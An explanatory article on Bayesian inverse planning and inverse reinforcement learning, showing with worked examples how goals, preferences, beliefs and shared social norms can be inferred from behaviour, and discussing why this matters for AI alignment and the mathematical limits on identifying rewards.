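# Inferring human goals, values and norms with Bayesian models of decision-making

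## Goals, values and norms as hidden causes of behaviour

Bayesian models of decision-making describe mathematically how a person's goals, values and beliefs, together with the norms of the people around them, lead to what the person does. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers run these models in reverse. They observe what someone does or says, consider which hidden causes would have made that behaviour likely, and estimate how probable each cause is. When the model describes a person planning, the method is called inverse planning.

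*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a visitor to a foreign country who walks into a cafeteria that has a tray-return point but no sign explaining what diners should do with their trays. One diner returns her tray, perhaps because she likes doing so or perhaps because there is a rule. A second diner gets up to leave without returning his, which makes a rule seem less likely. When a third diner loudly scolds him for it, a rule seems likely again, and the visitor has also learned something about each of the three people.

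### Goals, desires, values and norms

The visitor is weighing several kinds of explanation, and the everyday words for them overlap. A goal is a state of affairs that a person is acting to bring about. The first diner's goal is to have her tray in the rack. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) start from much the same idea, but concede that it is too rigid for much of what people attribute to one another, since a goal can change halfway or include smaller goals. A desire is looser, because a person can want something without acting on it. The second diner may have wanted a tidy room and still left his tray because his bus was due.

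A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges goals, actions or outcomes as better or worse. Values apply across many situations. Obedience and honesty, for example, may matter at work, at school, in sport and in politics, with family and with strangers (European Social Survey, 2023). The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats this breadth as the feature that separates values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Schwartz (2022) lists it among six features that all values share. A diner who values consideration for others might return her tray, hold a door for someone and keep her voice down on the train.

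A norm is a rule that a group treats as binding on its members and that requires or forbids some conduct. The set of norms in force in a group is its normative system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (revised 2025), norms typically appear as common patterns of behaviour that social pressure and sanctions keep in place. A sanction, such as the scolding in the cafeteria, is an act that punishes or expresses approval of someone's conduct.

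A regularity alone does not make a norm in this sense. If nearly every diner sits by the window, the visitor can predict that the next one will too, but nobody would scold a man for sitting by the door. Such a regularity is called a descriptive norm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* distinguishes expectations about what people should do from statistical expectations about what they will do. A norm can also exist without a regularity, since a tray rule can be in force while half the diners break it. Tan and Ong leave descriptive norms out of their model because anyone can learn them directly by observation. A binding norm has to be inferred, because the same walk across the room could come from a rule or from a personal preference.

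Philosophers disagree about what norms are. Some take them to be social practices, others preferences that depend on what people expect of one another, and still others attitudes that members of a group share. Tan and Ong study how ordinary people understand norms, so they leave the philosophical question open. They need only assume that the people in a given setting share the norm and that the norm, along with their individual desires, influences what they do.

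### From actions back to causes

To infer a rule from an action, the visitor first needs a generative model, which specifies the possible hidden causes and how probable each observable effect would be under them. Anyone with the model could use it to simulate plausible data. In the cafeteria, the hidden causes might be whether there is a tray norm and how much each diner likes or dislikes returning trays. Together, these determine how likely a diner is to return the tray and how likely an onlooker is to object when someone does not.

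Bayes' rule turns the model round. How strongly one should believe a hypothesis after seeing some evidence depends on the prior, which is one's belief in it beforehand, and on the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The resulting belief is the posterior. With N for "there is a tray norm" and A for the action that the visitor saw, the rule is:

P(N | A) = P(A | N) × P(N) / P(A)

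The vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the overall probability of seeing that action, whether or not there is a norm. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the two hypotheses add up to one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the visitor starts with a 50 per cent belief that there is a norm, and thinks that 80 per cent of diners would return their trays if there were one and 40 per cent if there were not. Seeing the first diner return a tray raises the probability of a norm to 67 per cent. The second diner leaves a tray behind, which is three times as probable without a norm as with one (60 per cent against 20), so the probability falls to 40 per cent. Suppose also that an onlooker would scold the second diner in 30 per cent of such cases if the norm existed and in 3 per cent if it did not. A scolding then raises the probability to 87 per cent. It raises the probability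 by more than the breach lowered it, because people seldom scold strangers over a matter of taste. Participants in Tan and Ong's experiment shifted their judgments in the same directions after a breach and after someone objected to it.

Unlike evidence about a desire, evidence about a norm accumulates across people. When a visitor watches diners handle their trays, each diner's behaviour is evidence about the same rule, but one diner's fondness for tidiness is almost no evidence about another's tastes. The visitor can therefore learn the rule from a few strangers without working out what each of them is like.

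Inverse planning derives likelihoods such as 80 and 40 per cent from the general assumption that people act more or less sensibly to get what they want. An observer could instead estimate them by counting diners for months in cafeterias with and without the rule, and some earlier computer programs for recognising people's plans did need large sets of recorded actions. But counting fails in a cafeteria with a different layout, while the assumption also applies in places the observer has never seen.

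### Planning and reward

Researchers usually make "acting sensibly" precise with a Markov decision process, a model of one agent who acts step by step in an environment. It has four main parts:

- states, each of which describes everything relevant about the situation at one moment;
- actions, which are the moves open to the agent in each state;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state;
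- rewards, which are numbers for how good or bad a state or a step is for the agent.

"Markov" means that the present state contains all that matters for what comes next. A reward here is a measure of what the agent wants, and need not be something that anyone gives it. A cost is a negative reward. Many versions also include a discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

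Baker and colleagues illustrate the idea with golf. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. Where the ball lands is uncertain, especially for difficult shots. Each shot counts as one against the player, so a rational player tries to finish in as few as possible. Their second example is a restaurant kitchen, where the state includes the staff, the burners and the ingredients. Sending a cook for two eggs is a step towards making either a frittata or a soufflé, so an observer who saw only that errand could not tell which dish the chef was making.

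Planning means looking ahead and choosing actions for the total reward they are expected to bring. A policy is a complete plan, which fixes what the agent does in every state. In the cafeteria, every step takes the diner a little effort, so if she simply wanted to leave, she would have no reason to walk to the far end. Her walk is informative because it takes effort. If the rack stood beside the exit, returning the tray would take none, and the visitor would learn much less from it. Real diners also hesitate and forget things, so in these models people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best.

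Goals, values and norms all have to be expressed as parts of the reward. A goal is the simplest case: in the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, each move lowers the agent's total reward until it reaches the goal. The nearest counterpart to a value is a weight that stays the same from one situation to the next. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a sum of known features of the situation, multiplied by weights of this sort. A norm can enter as a penalty that applies to everyone in the group. These modelling choices affect what can be inferred. A reward function fitted to the first diner alone would show that she found returning the tray worth the walk, but not whether she enjoyed the walk or feared a scolding. To tell these apart, the modeller has to represent them as different causes and observe more than one person.

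### Origins in AI and in cognitive science

The method has two origins. The older is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act in ways that maximise its reward. Normally the designer supplies the reward. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the opposite problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are many of these, so they used a rule of thumb and picked the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior ones.

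In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) inferred a probability distribution over reward functions, because the same behaviour can fit several of them. In their example, an expert keeps returning to one state and there chooses an action that leads back to it with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The high reward could be in any of the three states. Ramachandran and Amir therefore started from a prior over reward functions and updated it by treating each of the expert's actions as evidence. Their method does not require the expert to be infallible or the observer to know the expert's whole policy. When the expert is optimal and the policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier method returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior, one under which most states probably carry little or no reward. In simulations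 with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones.

The other line of work began with the question of how people explain one another's actions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) describes a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may have noticed she was going the wrong way, remembered something she had left behind or seen someone she wanted to avoid. Onlookers think of such explanations at once, although many combinations of belief and desire fit what they saw. Vision scientists had long described sight as "inverse graphics", because a graphics program computes an image from a scene, while the eye and brain recover the scene from the image. By analogy, Baker and colleagues called the onlookers' inference inverse planning.

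Baker and colleagues could draw on earlier experiments with infants. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues had babies who could not yet speak watch a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. Once the obstacle was gone, the babies looked longer at the curved jump than at a straight path, which suggests they had expected the circle to take the efficient route. Baker and colleagues considered inverse reinforcement learning the closest existing method to this kind of reasoning. But they thought it too unconstrained, because people attribute goals with a definite structure, such as reaching an object or passing a certain spot on the way, and the prior should reflect that.

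The hypothesis that people understand one another by inverse planning, and the models built on it, later became known as Bayesian theory of mind. Researchers first applied it to inferences about the beliefs, desires and emotions of individuals and small groups, and about whether people were cooperating. When Tan and Ong extended it to norms in 2019, they found plenty of work on what norms are, how they arise and how people enforce them, but very little on how anyone infers them.

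### The interest of AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want or with standards that people endorse. Inverse planning matters to alignment because instructions leave most of what people want unsaid. Tan Zhi-Xuan gives an example (Tan, in *Research Statement*, 2024) in which a person puts three plates on the dining table and says, "Can you get the forks and knives?" A helper who has seen the plates will bring three of each, while one who has seen no plates should be unsure how many to bring and should ask. The speaker also leaves unsaid that the forks must not come from a neighbour's kitchen, which is a norm rather than part of the speaker's goal.

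Reward functions can be hard to write down in advance. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where it may be difficult to specify exactly how to trade one consideration off against another. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot in which both players are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not initially know. In *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan (2025) covers inference over hundreds of possible goals, the interpretation of ambiguous instructions with the help of a large language model, and simulated agents that learn a society's norms by watching its members.

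The common alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a system's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The procedure learns from the ratings without modelling the person who gives them, so it does not separate the rater's goals from their mistakes or from the house rules they were following.

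Extending the method from goals to norms raises two questions. The first is whether an observer can infer norms reliably. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) keep the computation manageable by having each agent assume that all the others know the norms for certain and plan to comply with them, though they acknowledge that the others may be just as uncertain. In the cafeteria, a tourist would assume that every other diner is a local, including the other tourists. The second question is whether an inferred norm should guide an AI system, or whether something else, such as instructions or preferences, is a better alignment target (the thing the system is supposed to conform to). If a cafeteria's regulars scolded anyone who shared a table with a foreigner, the calculation that uncovered the tray rule would uncover this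 norm just as easily, but it would not show that this norm is worse.

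## How inverse planning works, step by step

The likelihoods in the first cafeteria calculation were made up. We begin with a simple case, one person with two possible goals, to show how inverse planning computes them.

A woman steps from a side passage into the middle of a corridor, with a coffee machine (goal A) four steps to her left and a printer (goal B) four steps to her right. To infer which one she wants, an observer lists the possible goals, works out how good each move would be under each goal, converts those values into probabilities for each move that allow for mistakes, and applies Bayes' rule every time she moves.

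### Listing the goals

The observer starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. Here the hypotheses are A and B, at 0.5 each. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which is about designing animations that lead viewers to infer the intended goals, also uses equal priors, to represent an observer who knows nothing about the characters. Other models build in some general knowledge. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which models the inferences people draw from situations described in words, gives nearer objects higher priors. It measures nearness by the length of the shortest plan for reaching the object, so something on the far side of a wall can count as distant.

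Enough evidence will usually correct a poor prior, but it can't add a missing hypothesis, because Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the hypotheses the observer starts with. If the woman is heading for a window that the observer never considered as a goal, the observer can watch her all the way there and still conclude that she wants coffee. Researchers normally write the list of hypotheses by hand for each experiment. The software in *AutoToM* (2025) instead proposes a model for each new question, including which mental states to consider, and adjusts the model as it goes.

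### Planning forward under each goal

For each goal, the observer works out what someone with that goal would do. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 until she arrives, and nothing after that. The value of an action a in state s under goal g, written Q_g(s, a), is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and then acts optimally. Under goal A, going left is worth −4. Going right is worth −6, because she would take one step the wrong way, one step back, and then the original four steps. Under goal B, the two values are swapped.

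In a maze, where steps are harder to count than in a corridor, a computer can work backwards from the goal. The squares next to the goal are worth −1, the squares next to those −2, and so on until every square has a value. In the mazes Baker and colleagues used in their 2009 experiments, an agent could move in eight directions or stay put. They subtracted √2 for a diagonal move, because it covers more ground, and as much for standing still as for a straight step, so that a rational agent would keep going. When an action can have several outcomes, as in golf, Q is an average over them.

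The observer assumes that the woman knows where both machines are, prefers not to walk further than necessary, and considers the whole route before setting off. According to *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), assuming rationality is what makes the inference possible, since infinitely many mental states could explain any given behaviour. Without that assumption, wanting coffee would explain a step to the left no better than wanting the printer and having a habit of walking away from whatever she wants.

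### From values to probabilities

A perfect planner who wanted coffee would always go left. To allow for mistakes, the usual model makes people Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose actions according to this rule:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, with e about 2.718, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the exponentials into probabilities, the observer divides each one by the sum over all the available actions. With β = 1, the probability that the woman goes left if she wants coffee is:

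P(left | A) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.0183 / (0.0183 + 0.0025) = 0.88

She goes right with the remaining probability of 0.12. If she wants the printer, the two probabilities swap. Only the difference between the values matters, so the probabilities would be the same if both routes were a hundred steps longer. Some papers define Q as a cost instead of a value. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), for example, does this and puts a minus sign in front of β, which gives the same rule.

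The number β sets how closely the person's choices follow the values. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so every action is equally probable whatever the person wants, and the observer learns nothing by watching. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1, split equally if several actions tie for best. In that limit, the observer could identify the goal from a single move, but would permanently rule out the true goal if the person made one mistake. If the woman stepped left and then right, which a perfect planner would never do for either goal, Bayes' rule would require the observer to divide zero by zero.

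Between these extremes, the probability of a correct first step is 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 2. Baker and colleagues note that a high β fits direct paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well and none closely. They chose the value that best matched their participants' judgments, which was 2.0 in their first experiment. This value can only be interpreted relative to the units of reward, because halving every cost and doubling β leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone is following weak preferences carefully or strong ones carelessly.

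The rule also describes only one sort of mistake. It treats each slip as independent of the one before and makes large slips rare. A wrong step that adds two to the length of the journey has a probability of 0.12, while one that adds ten has a probability of less than one in 20,000. But people also make errors that persist, such as walking the full length of a corridor to a machine that they have forgotten is broken. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* therefore limits the rule to unsystematic deviations from the best action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) makes the same criticism, distinguishing mistakes in the goal, the plan and the single action. A Boltzmann agent makes mistakes only in single actions, so an observer who relies on this rule may mistake a badly planned route for evidence of a different goal.

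### Updating after each action

The observer now has everything that Bayes' rule needs:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The woman takes one step to the left. The probability that she wants coffee becomes:

P(A | left) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

She takes a second step left. Strictly speaking, the values have changed, because she is now three steps from the coffee machine and five from the printer. Under goal A, left is worth −3 and right −5; under goal B, left is worth −7 and right −5. The differences are still 2, however, so the likelihoods are again 0.88 and 0.12:

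P(A | left, left) = (0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.98

Each step to the left multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by e², or about 7.4. An observer who started out 90 per cent sure that the goal was the printer would put the probability of coffee at 45 per cent after one step and 86 per cent after two.

The observer's inference depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose we add a snack machine right beside the coffee machine as a third goal, and give all three goals the same prior. After the same two steps, the probability of coffee is only 0.50, because every step towards the coffee is also a step towards the snacks. The observer's near-certainty in the first version depended on the list having no snack machine.

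The observer can use the same quantities to predict the next move, by averaging the move's probability under each goal, weighted by that goal's current probability. After one step left, the chance that the next step will also be to the left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

If the woman goes left and then right, the two steps cancel and the observer is back at 0.5. An ordinary onlooker would suspect that she had changed her mind, but the calculation assumes that goals stay fixed. Baker and colleagues built a second model in which the goal can change after any step with a certain probability, and a third in which the agent may have a subgoal on the way, such as posting a letter. In the second model, if the woman has a one-in-four chance of switching to the other goal after each step, going left and then right gives a probability of 0.77 that her goal is now the printer. If goals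 could change arbitrarily after every step, only her latest step would count. Baker and colleagues used this limiting case to represent the rule of thumb that people want whatever they most recently moved towards.

### How much someone wants something

A goal specifies what a person wants but not how much she wants it. To infer both, the observer replaces the list of goals with a list of reward functions, as Ramachandran and Amir did, and keeps the other steps the same. A reward function can also describe how enjoyment of an object depends on distance. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, contrasts a drinking fountain, which is rewarding only to someone standing next to it, with a flower, which is most beautiful from close by but gives some pleasure from further away. The paper describes each object by two numbers, the size of the reward at the object and the distance at which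 the reward falls to zero. Someone may therefore reach her goal by stopping halfway to a flower, though not by stopping halfway to a fountain.

The effort a person makes to get something is evidence of how strongly they prefer it. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models a hungry student choosing between food trucks parked around a campus building. Each truck has a utility for him (a number for how much he would enjoy eating there), and each step he walks subtracts a small amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step subtracts 1 and he walks to a truck five steps further away than another. The observer starts with three equally probable hypotheses: he likes the two trucks equally, he prefers the further one by 5, or he prefers it by 10. After subtracting 5 for the extra walk, the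 further truck is worse by 5, equal, or better by 5. With β = 1, the probability that he would choose it is 0.007, 0.5 or 0.993. After seeing him choose it, the observer assigns the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.004, 0.33 and 0.66.

Utilities can take infinitely many values, so Baker and colleagues considered only those on an evenly spaced grid. They also assumed that the student's tastes stay the same during one walk, though his beliefs may change.

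### Mistaken beliefs

The observer in the corridor assumed that the woman knew where everything was. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance she has the two ends of the corridor mixed up. The observer now has four hypotheses to consider, because each goal can be paired with a correct or a mistaken belief. A step to the left has a probability of 0.88 if she wants coffee and knows the way, or if she wants the printer and is misinformed. After one step to the left, the probability that she wants coffee is now 0.80 instead of 0.88, and after two it is 0.89 instead of 0.98. It never rises above 0.90, however many steps she takes, because a misinformed person looking for the printer would walk to the left just as steadily. Her behaviour on arrival is far more informative. If she sees the coffee machine, turns round and walks to the other end, she was probably looking for the printer in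 the wrong place.

To include beliefs, modellers replace the Markov decision process with a partially observable one, in which the agent does not see the whole state. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the states that might be real. She updates it with what she sees, and she plans from her belief and not from the facts. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had already modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires together, and the food-truck model of 2017 also covers what the agent sees. For a single action A, with B₀ and B₁ for the student's beliefs before and after he looks, V for what he sees, D for his desires and S for the real situation, the posterior is:

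P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The formula follows the order of events when read from right to left. The student starts in some situation with some beliefs and desires. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and acts on them according to the Boltzmann rule.

In the main example, a campus has two parking spots for three food trucks, so the Korean and Lebanese trucks are there but the Mexican one is not. The student can see the Korean truck when he leaves his office. He walks past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other spot, then goes back to the Korean one. An observer who assumes he knew which trucks were there can explain this only as a blunder, because he had no reason to go round the building if he preferred Korean food, and no reason to come back if he preferred Lebanese. An observer who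 allows for false beliefs can explain the whole walk by inferring that he likes Mexican food best and Korean second, and that he thought the Mexican truck would be round the corner.

An observer can also infer things she cannot see from how someone acts. If the far spot is hidden from her and the student goes round the building and does not come back, there is probably a truck there, and he probably likes it better than the Korean one. In Ying and colleagues' game, a player can watch an expert who knows which wizard has the amulet that opens a barrier, and so find the amulet without searching. The player has to work out the expert's goal at the same time, because an expert who needs a different amulet will walk towards a different wizard.

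Adding beliefs makes the list of hypotheses much longer. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the agent knows everything but the observer doesn't, so the program lists every combination of goal and starting state, weights each one, and multiplies that weight by the likelihood of each new action. When the agent may be uncertain too, the program must also list possible degrees of belief. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) keeps that list finite by dividing belief into a fixed number of equal portions and distributing them over the possible states in every way. Three portions and three states allow 10 beliefs, but ten of each allow 92,378. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) simplifies the problem differently, by splitting a belief about the whole scene into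 separate beliefs about where each object is. Faster algorithms that plan only a few steps ahead can avoid some of the remaining work.

### Concern for another person

People also act for one another's sake, or to get in one another's way. Ullman and colleagues include this by making one agent's reward depend on another's. If Large is the agent who may help and Small is the agent whom Large may help, then:

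reward for Large = ρ × (expected reward for Small) − cost of Large's action

The number ρ measures how much Large cares about Small's welfare relative to Large's own effort. Large helps when ρ is positive and hinders when it is negative. The observer infers ρ in the same way as a taste in food. Suppose Large pushes a boulder out of the way, which takes 3 units of effort and is worth 2 units to Small. Compared with doing nothing, the push is worth −3 to Large if ρ = 0, −1 if ρ = 1, and 3 if ρ = 3. With β = 1, the probabilities of the push are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.95, respectively. Starting from equal priors on these three values of ρ, the observer ends up with a probability of 0.75 that ρ is 3.

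To work out what would help, Large must estimate what Small wants and will do next, and the observer must then reason about Large's reasoning. Each agent could go on modelling the other's model of itself forever. Ullman and colleagues avoided this by assuming that Small pursues only objects and treats everyone else's moves as random, with moves that take less effort being more likely. The observer does not need to know Small's goal in advance, because the calculation adds up the probabilities over every goal Small might have.

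### A norm that everyone shares

Tan and Ong put a norm into the model beside each person's desires. Write N for whether there is a tray norm, D₁ for the first diner's liking for returning trays and A₁ for what she does with hers, and so on up to the last diner, number n. In the simplest version, the posterior is:

P(N, D₁, …, Dₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) ∝ P(N) × P(D₁) P(A₁ | D₁, N) × … × P(Dₙ) P(Aₙ | Dₙ, N)

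Evidence about a norm accumulates across people because N appears in the likelihood of every diner's action, while each diner's D appears only in the likelihood of that diner's own action.

Take new numbers for the cafeteria. The prior probability of a norm is 0.5. Each person, independently of the others, likes returning trays with a probability of 0.2. People who like it, or who are under the norm, return their trays with a probability of 0.9, and everyone else with a probability of 0.1. For one diner whose tastes the visitor does not know:

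P(return | norm) = 0.9

P(return | no norm) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Now three different people return their trays. Their tastes are independent, so the visitor multiplies:

with a norm: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

without a norm: 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.0176

P(norm | three returns by three people) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.0176) = 0.98

The equal priors cancel out. If one person returns her tray on three different days, the figure with a norm is still 0.729. But without a norm the visitor can no longer multiply 0.26 by itself, because the same diner either likes returning trays on all three days or on none of them:

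without a norm: 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.1458 + 0.0008 = 0.1466

P(norm | three returns by one person) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.1466) = 0.83

| Trays returned | Norm, if each by a different person | Norm, if all by one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Very many | close to 1 | 0.83 |

The right-hand column stops rising for the same reason as the 0.90 in the corridor. A norm and a lasting personal liking predict equally well what the diner will do tomorrow, so watching her for another month would not help distinguish them.

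The same evidence changes what the visitor believes about individuals. After the first diner returns her tray, the probability that she likes doing so rises from 0.2 to 0.31. When two strangers also return their trays, it falls to 0.21, although she has done nothing more, because the norm is now the better explanation of her behaviour. If all three returns had been hers, the probability would be 0.33. If a fourth diner did not return his tray, the probability of the norm would fall from 0.98 to 0.85.

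A planner can produce the 0.9 and the 0.1, as it did the 0.88 in the corridor. With β = 1, someone chooses an action with probability 0.9 when it is better for her than the alternative by about 2.2. The figures therefore fit if the walk to the rack lowers a diner's reward by 2.2 and a liking, or a penalty for breaking the norm, outweighs the walk by 2.2. A diner with both motives would be even more reliable, but the example leaves that case out for simplicity. If diners also plan around one another's moves, the same kind of penalty can go into a Markov game, a model in which several agents act step by step in a shared environment, each with its own reward.

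In the tray example, the norm does not change people's tastes, and diners return their trays because they like to or because they ought to. Tan and Ong call this the joint-effect model and compare it to Kant's distinction between desire and duty. In a second model, which they associate with Hume, only desires lead to action, so a norm works by making people want to comply. If a norm raised the share of people who like returning trays from 0.2 to 0.5 and had no other effect, seeing three people each return a tray would raise the norm's probability to only 0.88. A third model combines the two, so that a norm both changes what people want and directly influences what they do. In all three models, an onlooker may also object to a breach either because of the norm or because they personally want the tray returned.

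The jump to 0.98 depends on the diners being separate sources of evidence about a rule that applies to all of them. If the three people are a family with identical tastes, they count as one person, and the probability is 0.83 again. If half the people in the cafeteria are tourists who have never heard of the rule, a diner has only a 0.58 probability of returning a tray when the norm exists, and three returns raise the probability of the norm to 0.92. A tray left behind also becomes weaker evidence against the norm. Among locals, a diner is more than seven times as likely to leave a tray behind without the norm as with it, but in the mixed crowd less than twice as likely.

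## Mathematical limits on what behaviour can reveal

A reward function that gives every state the same value makes all behaviour optimal, because no action is worse than any other. Watching a woman walk straight to a coffee machine therefore cannot rule out that she is indifferent to everything. Ng and Russell met this difficulty when they first worked on inferring rewards, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents the large number of possible reward functions as a key issue for each of its three methods. According to *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, many later papers have used the constant reward to illustrate why the problem is ill-posed.

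A reward function is identifiable if no other would fit unlimited data of the same kind equally well. If it is not identifiable, collecting more of that data cannot single it out. Under the Boltzmann rule, people choose better actions more often than worse ones. If a woman steps left more often than right, the rule excludes a constant reward, under which she would step each way equally often, but infinitely many other reward functions still fit her behaviour equally well.

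### Different rewards, same behaviour

Potential shaping is a recipe for producing them. The observer gives each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and γ is the discount factor. Each step adds potential that the next step subtracts, so no route gains an advantage over another.

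In the corridor, each step had a reward of −1, with no discounting (γ = 1). If the potential is minus the number of steps to the coffee machine, the reward for a step towards the machine rises to 0 and the reward for a step away falls to −2. The value of going left rises from −4 to 0, and the value of going right from −6 to −2. The difference is still 2, so the woman still goes left with a probability of 0.88. In the original account, she wants coffee and dislikes walking. In the new one, she has no interest in coffee and doesn't mind walking, except away from the left-hand end of the corridor. If someone moved the machine to the other end, she would turn round under the original account but not under the new one.

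Several papers from 2025 and 2026 work out exactly how much ambiguity remains. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces it to the fact that only differences in value between the available actions affect choices. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the whole set of rewards, using a close relative of the Boltzmann rule that adds a bonus for randomness:

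r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

In this formula, π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action, ν(s) is the value of being in a state, and E is an average over possible next states. The observer can choose any ν that is zero at the end of the task, and each choice gives exactly one reward function that explains the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and notes that behaviour also does not determine the reward for events that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that a better algorithm would not remove the ambiguity, because two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour also generate the same data.

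Modellers can choose a single reward function by convention, for instance by setting the reward for a certain action to zero, or by preferring reward functions that are zero almost everywhere. But the function they choose will be the person's real one only if the real one happens to fit the convention.

Random outcomes can also hide what a person values. Suppose a coffee machine delivers coffee nine times out of ten and plain hot water the tenth time. If coffee is worth 10 to someone and hot water nothing, pressing the button is worth 9 on average. It is also worth 9 to someone who gets nothing from coffee and 90 from hot water, so the two will press the button equally often. If the machine is fixed so that it always delivers coffee, pressing the button will be worth 10 to the first person and nothing to the second. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification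 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such ambiguity does no harm as long as a system uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it. They also prove that good results are not guaranteed in a different environment.

People's mistakes can make their preferences easier to infer. A perfect planner's choices reveal only which option is best. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses worse options, and how often she does so reveals how much worse they are. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A single move can therefore reveal the optimist's preference, but only to an observer who knows she is an optimist.

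### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing how a person plans. They define a planner as anything that turns a reward function into a policy, so a person's planner includes all their rationality, biases and habits. Behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward function. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

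Take a woman who returns her tray every day:

| How she chooses | Reward for returning | Reward for leaving it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Returns it |
| Always picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Returns it |
| Follows habit, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Returns it |

A waiter who wants to please her should leave her alone if she is rational and willing, and take the tray from her if she is perfectly anti-rational and hates returning it. If she acts from habit and is indifferent, it doesn't matter what he does.

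The same constructions work for a person's entire behaviour. In the general version of the top row, the person looks only one step ahead and receives a reward of 1 for whatever they do, which implies that someone who trips on the stairs enjoys tripping. Armstrong and Mindermann call all these explanations degenerate. A sensible explanation of the woman's behaviour would be that she likes a tidy room, dislikes the walk and occasionally forgets.

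More observation can't settle which reward function is the person's, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the same result, points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, either will do for making predictions. But a helper uses the inferred reward to decide what to do for someone, so the choice matters a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by regret, which is how much less reward a person gets than under the best possible policy. If the observer can't exclude any reward function, then for every policy the helper might follow, some reward function makes the regret at least half the worst possible.

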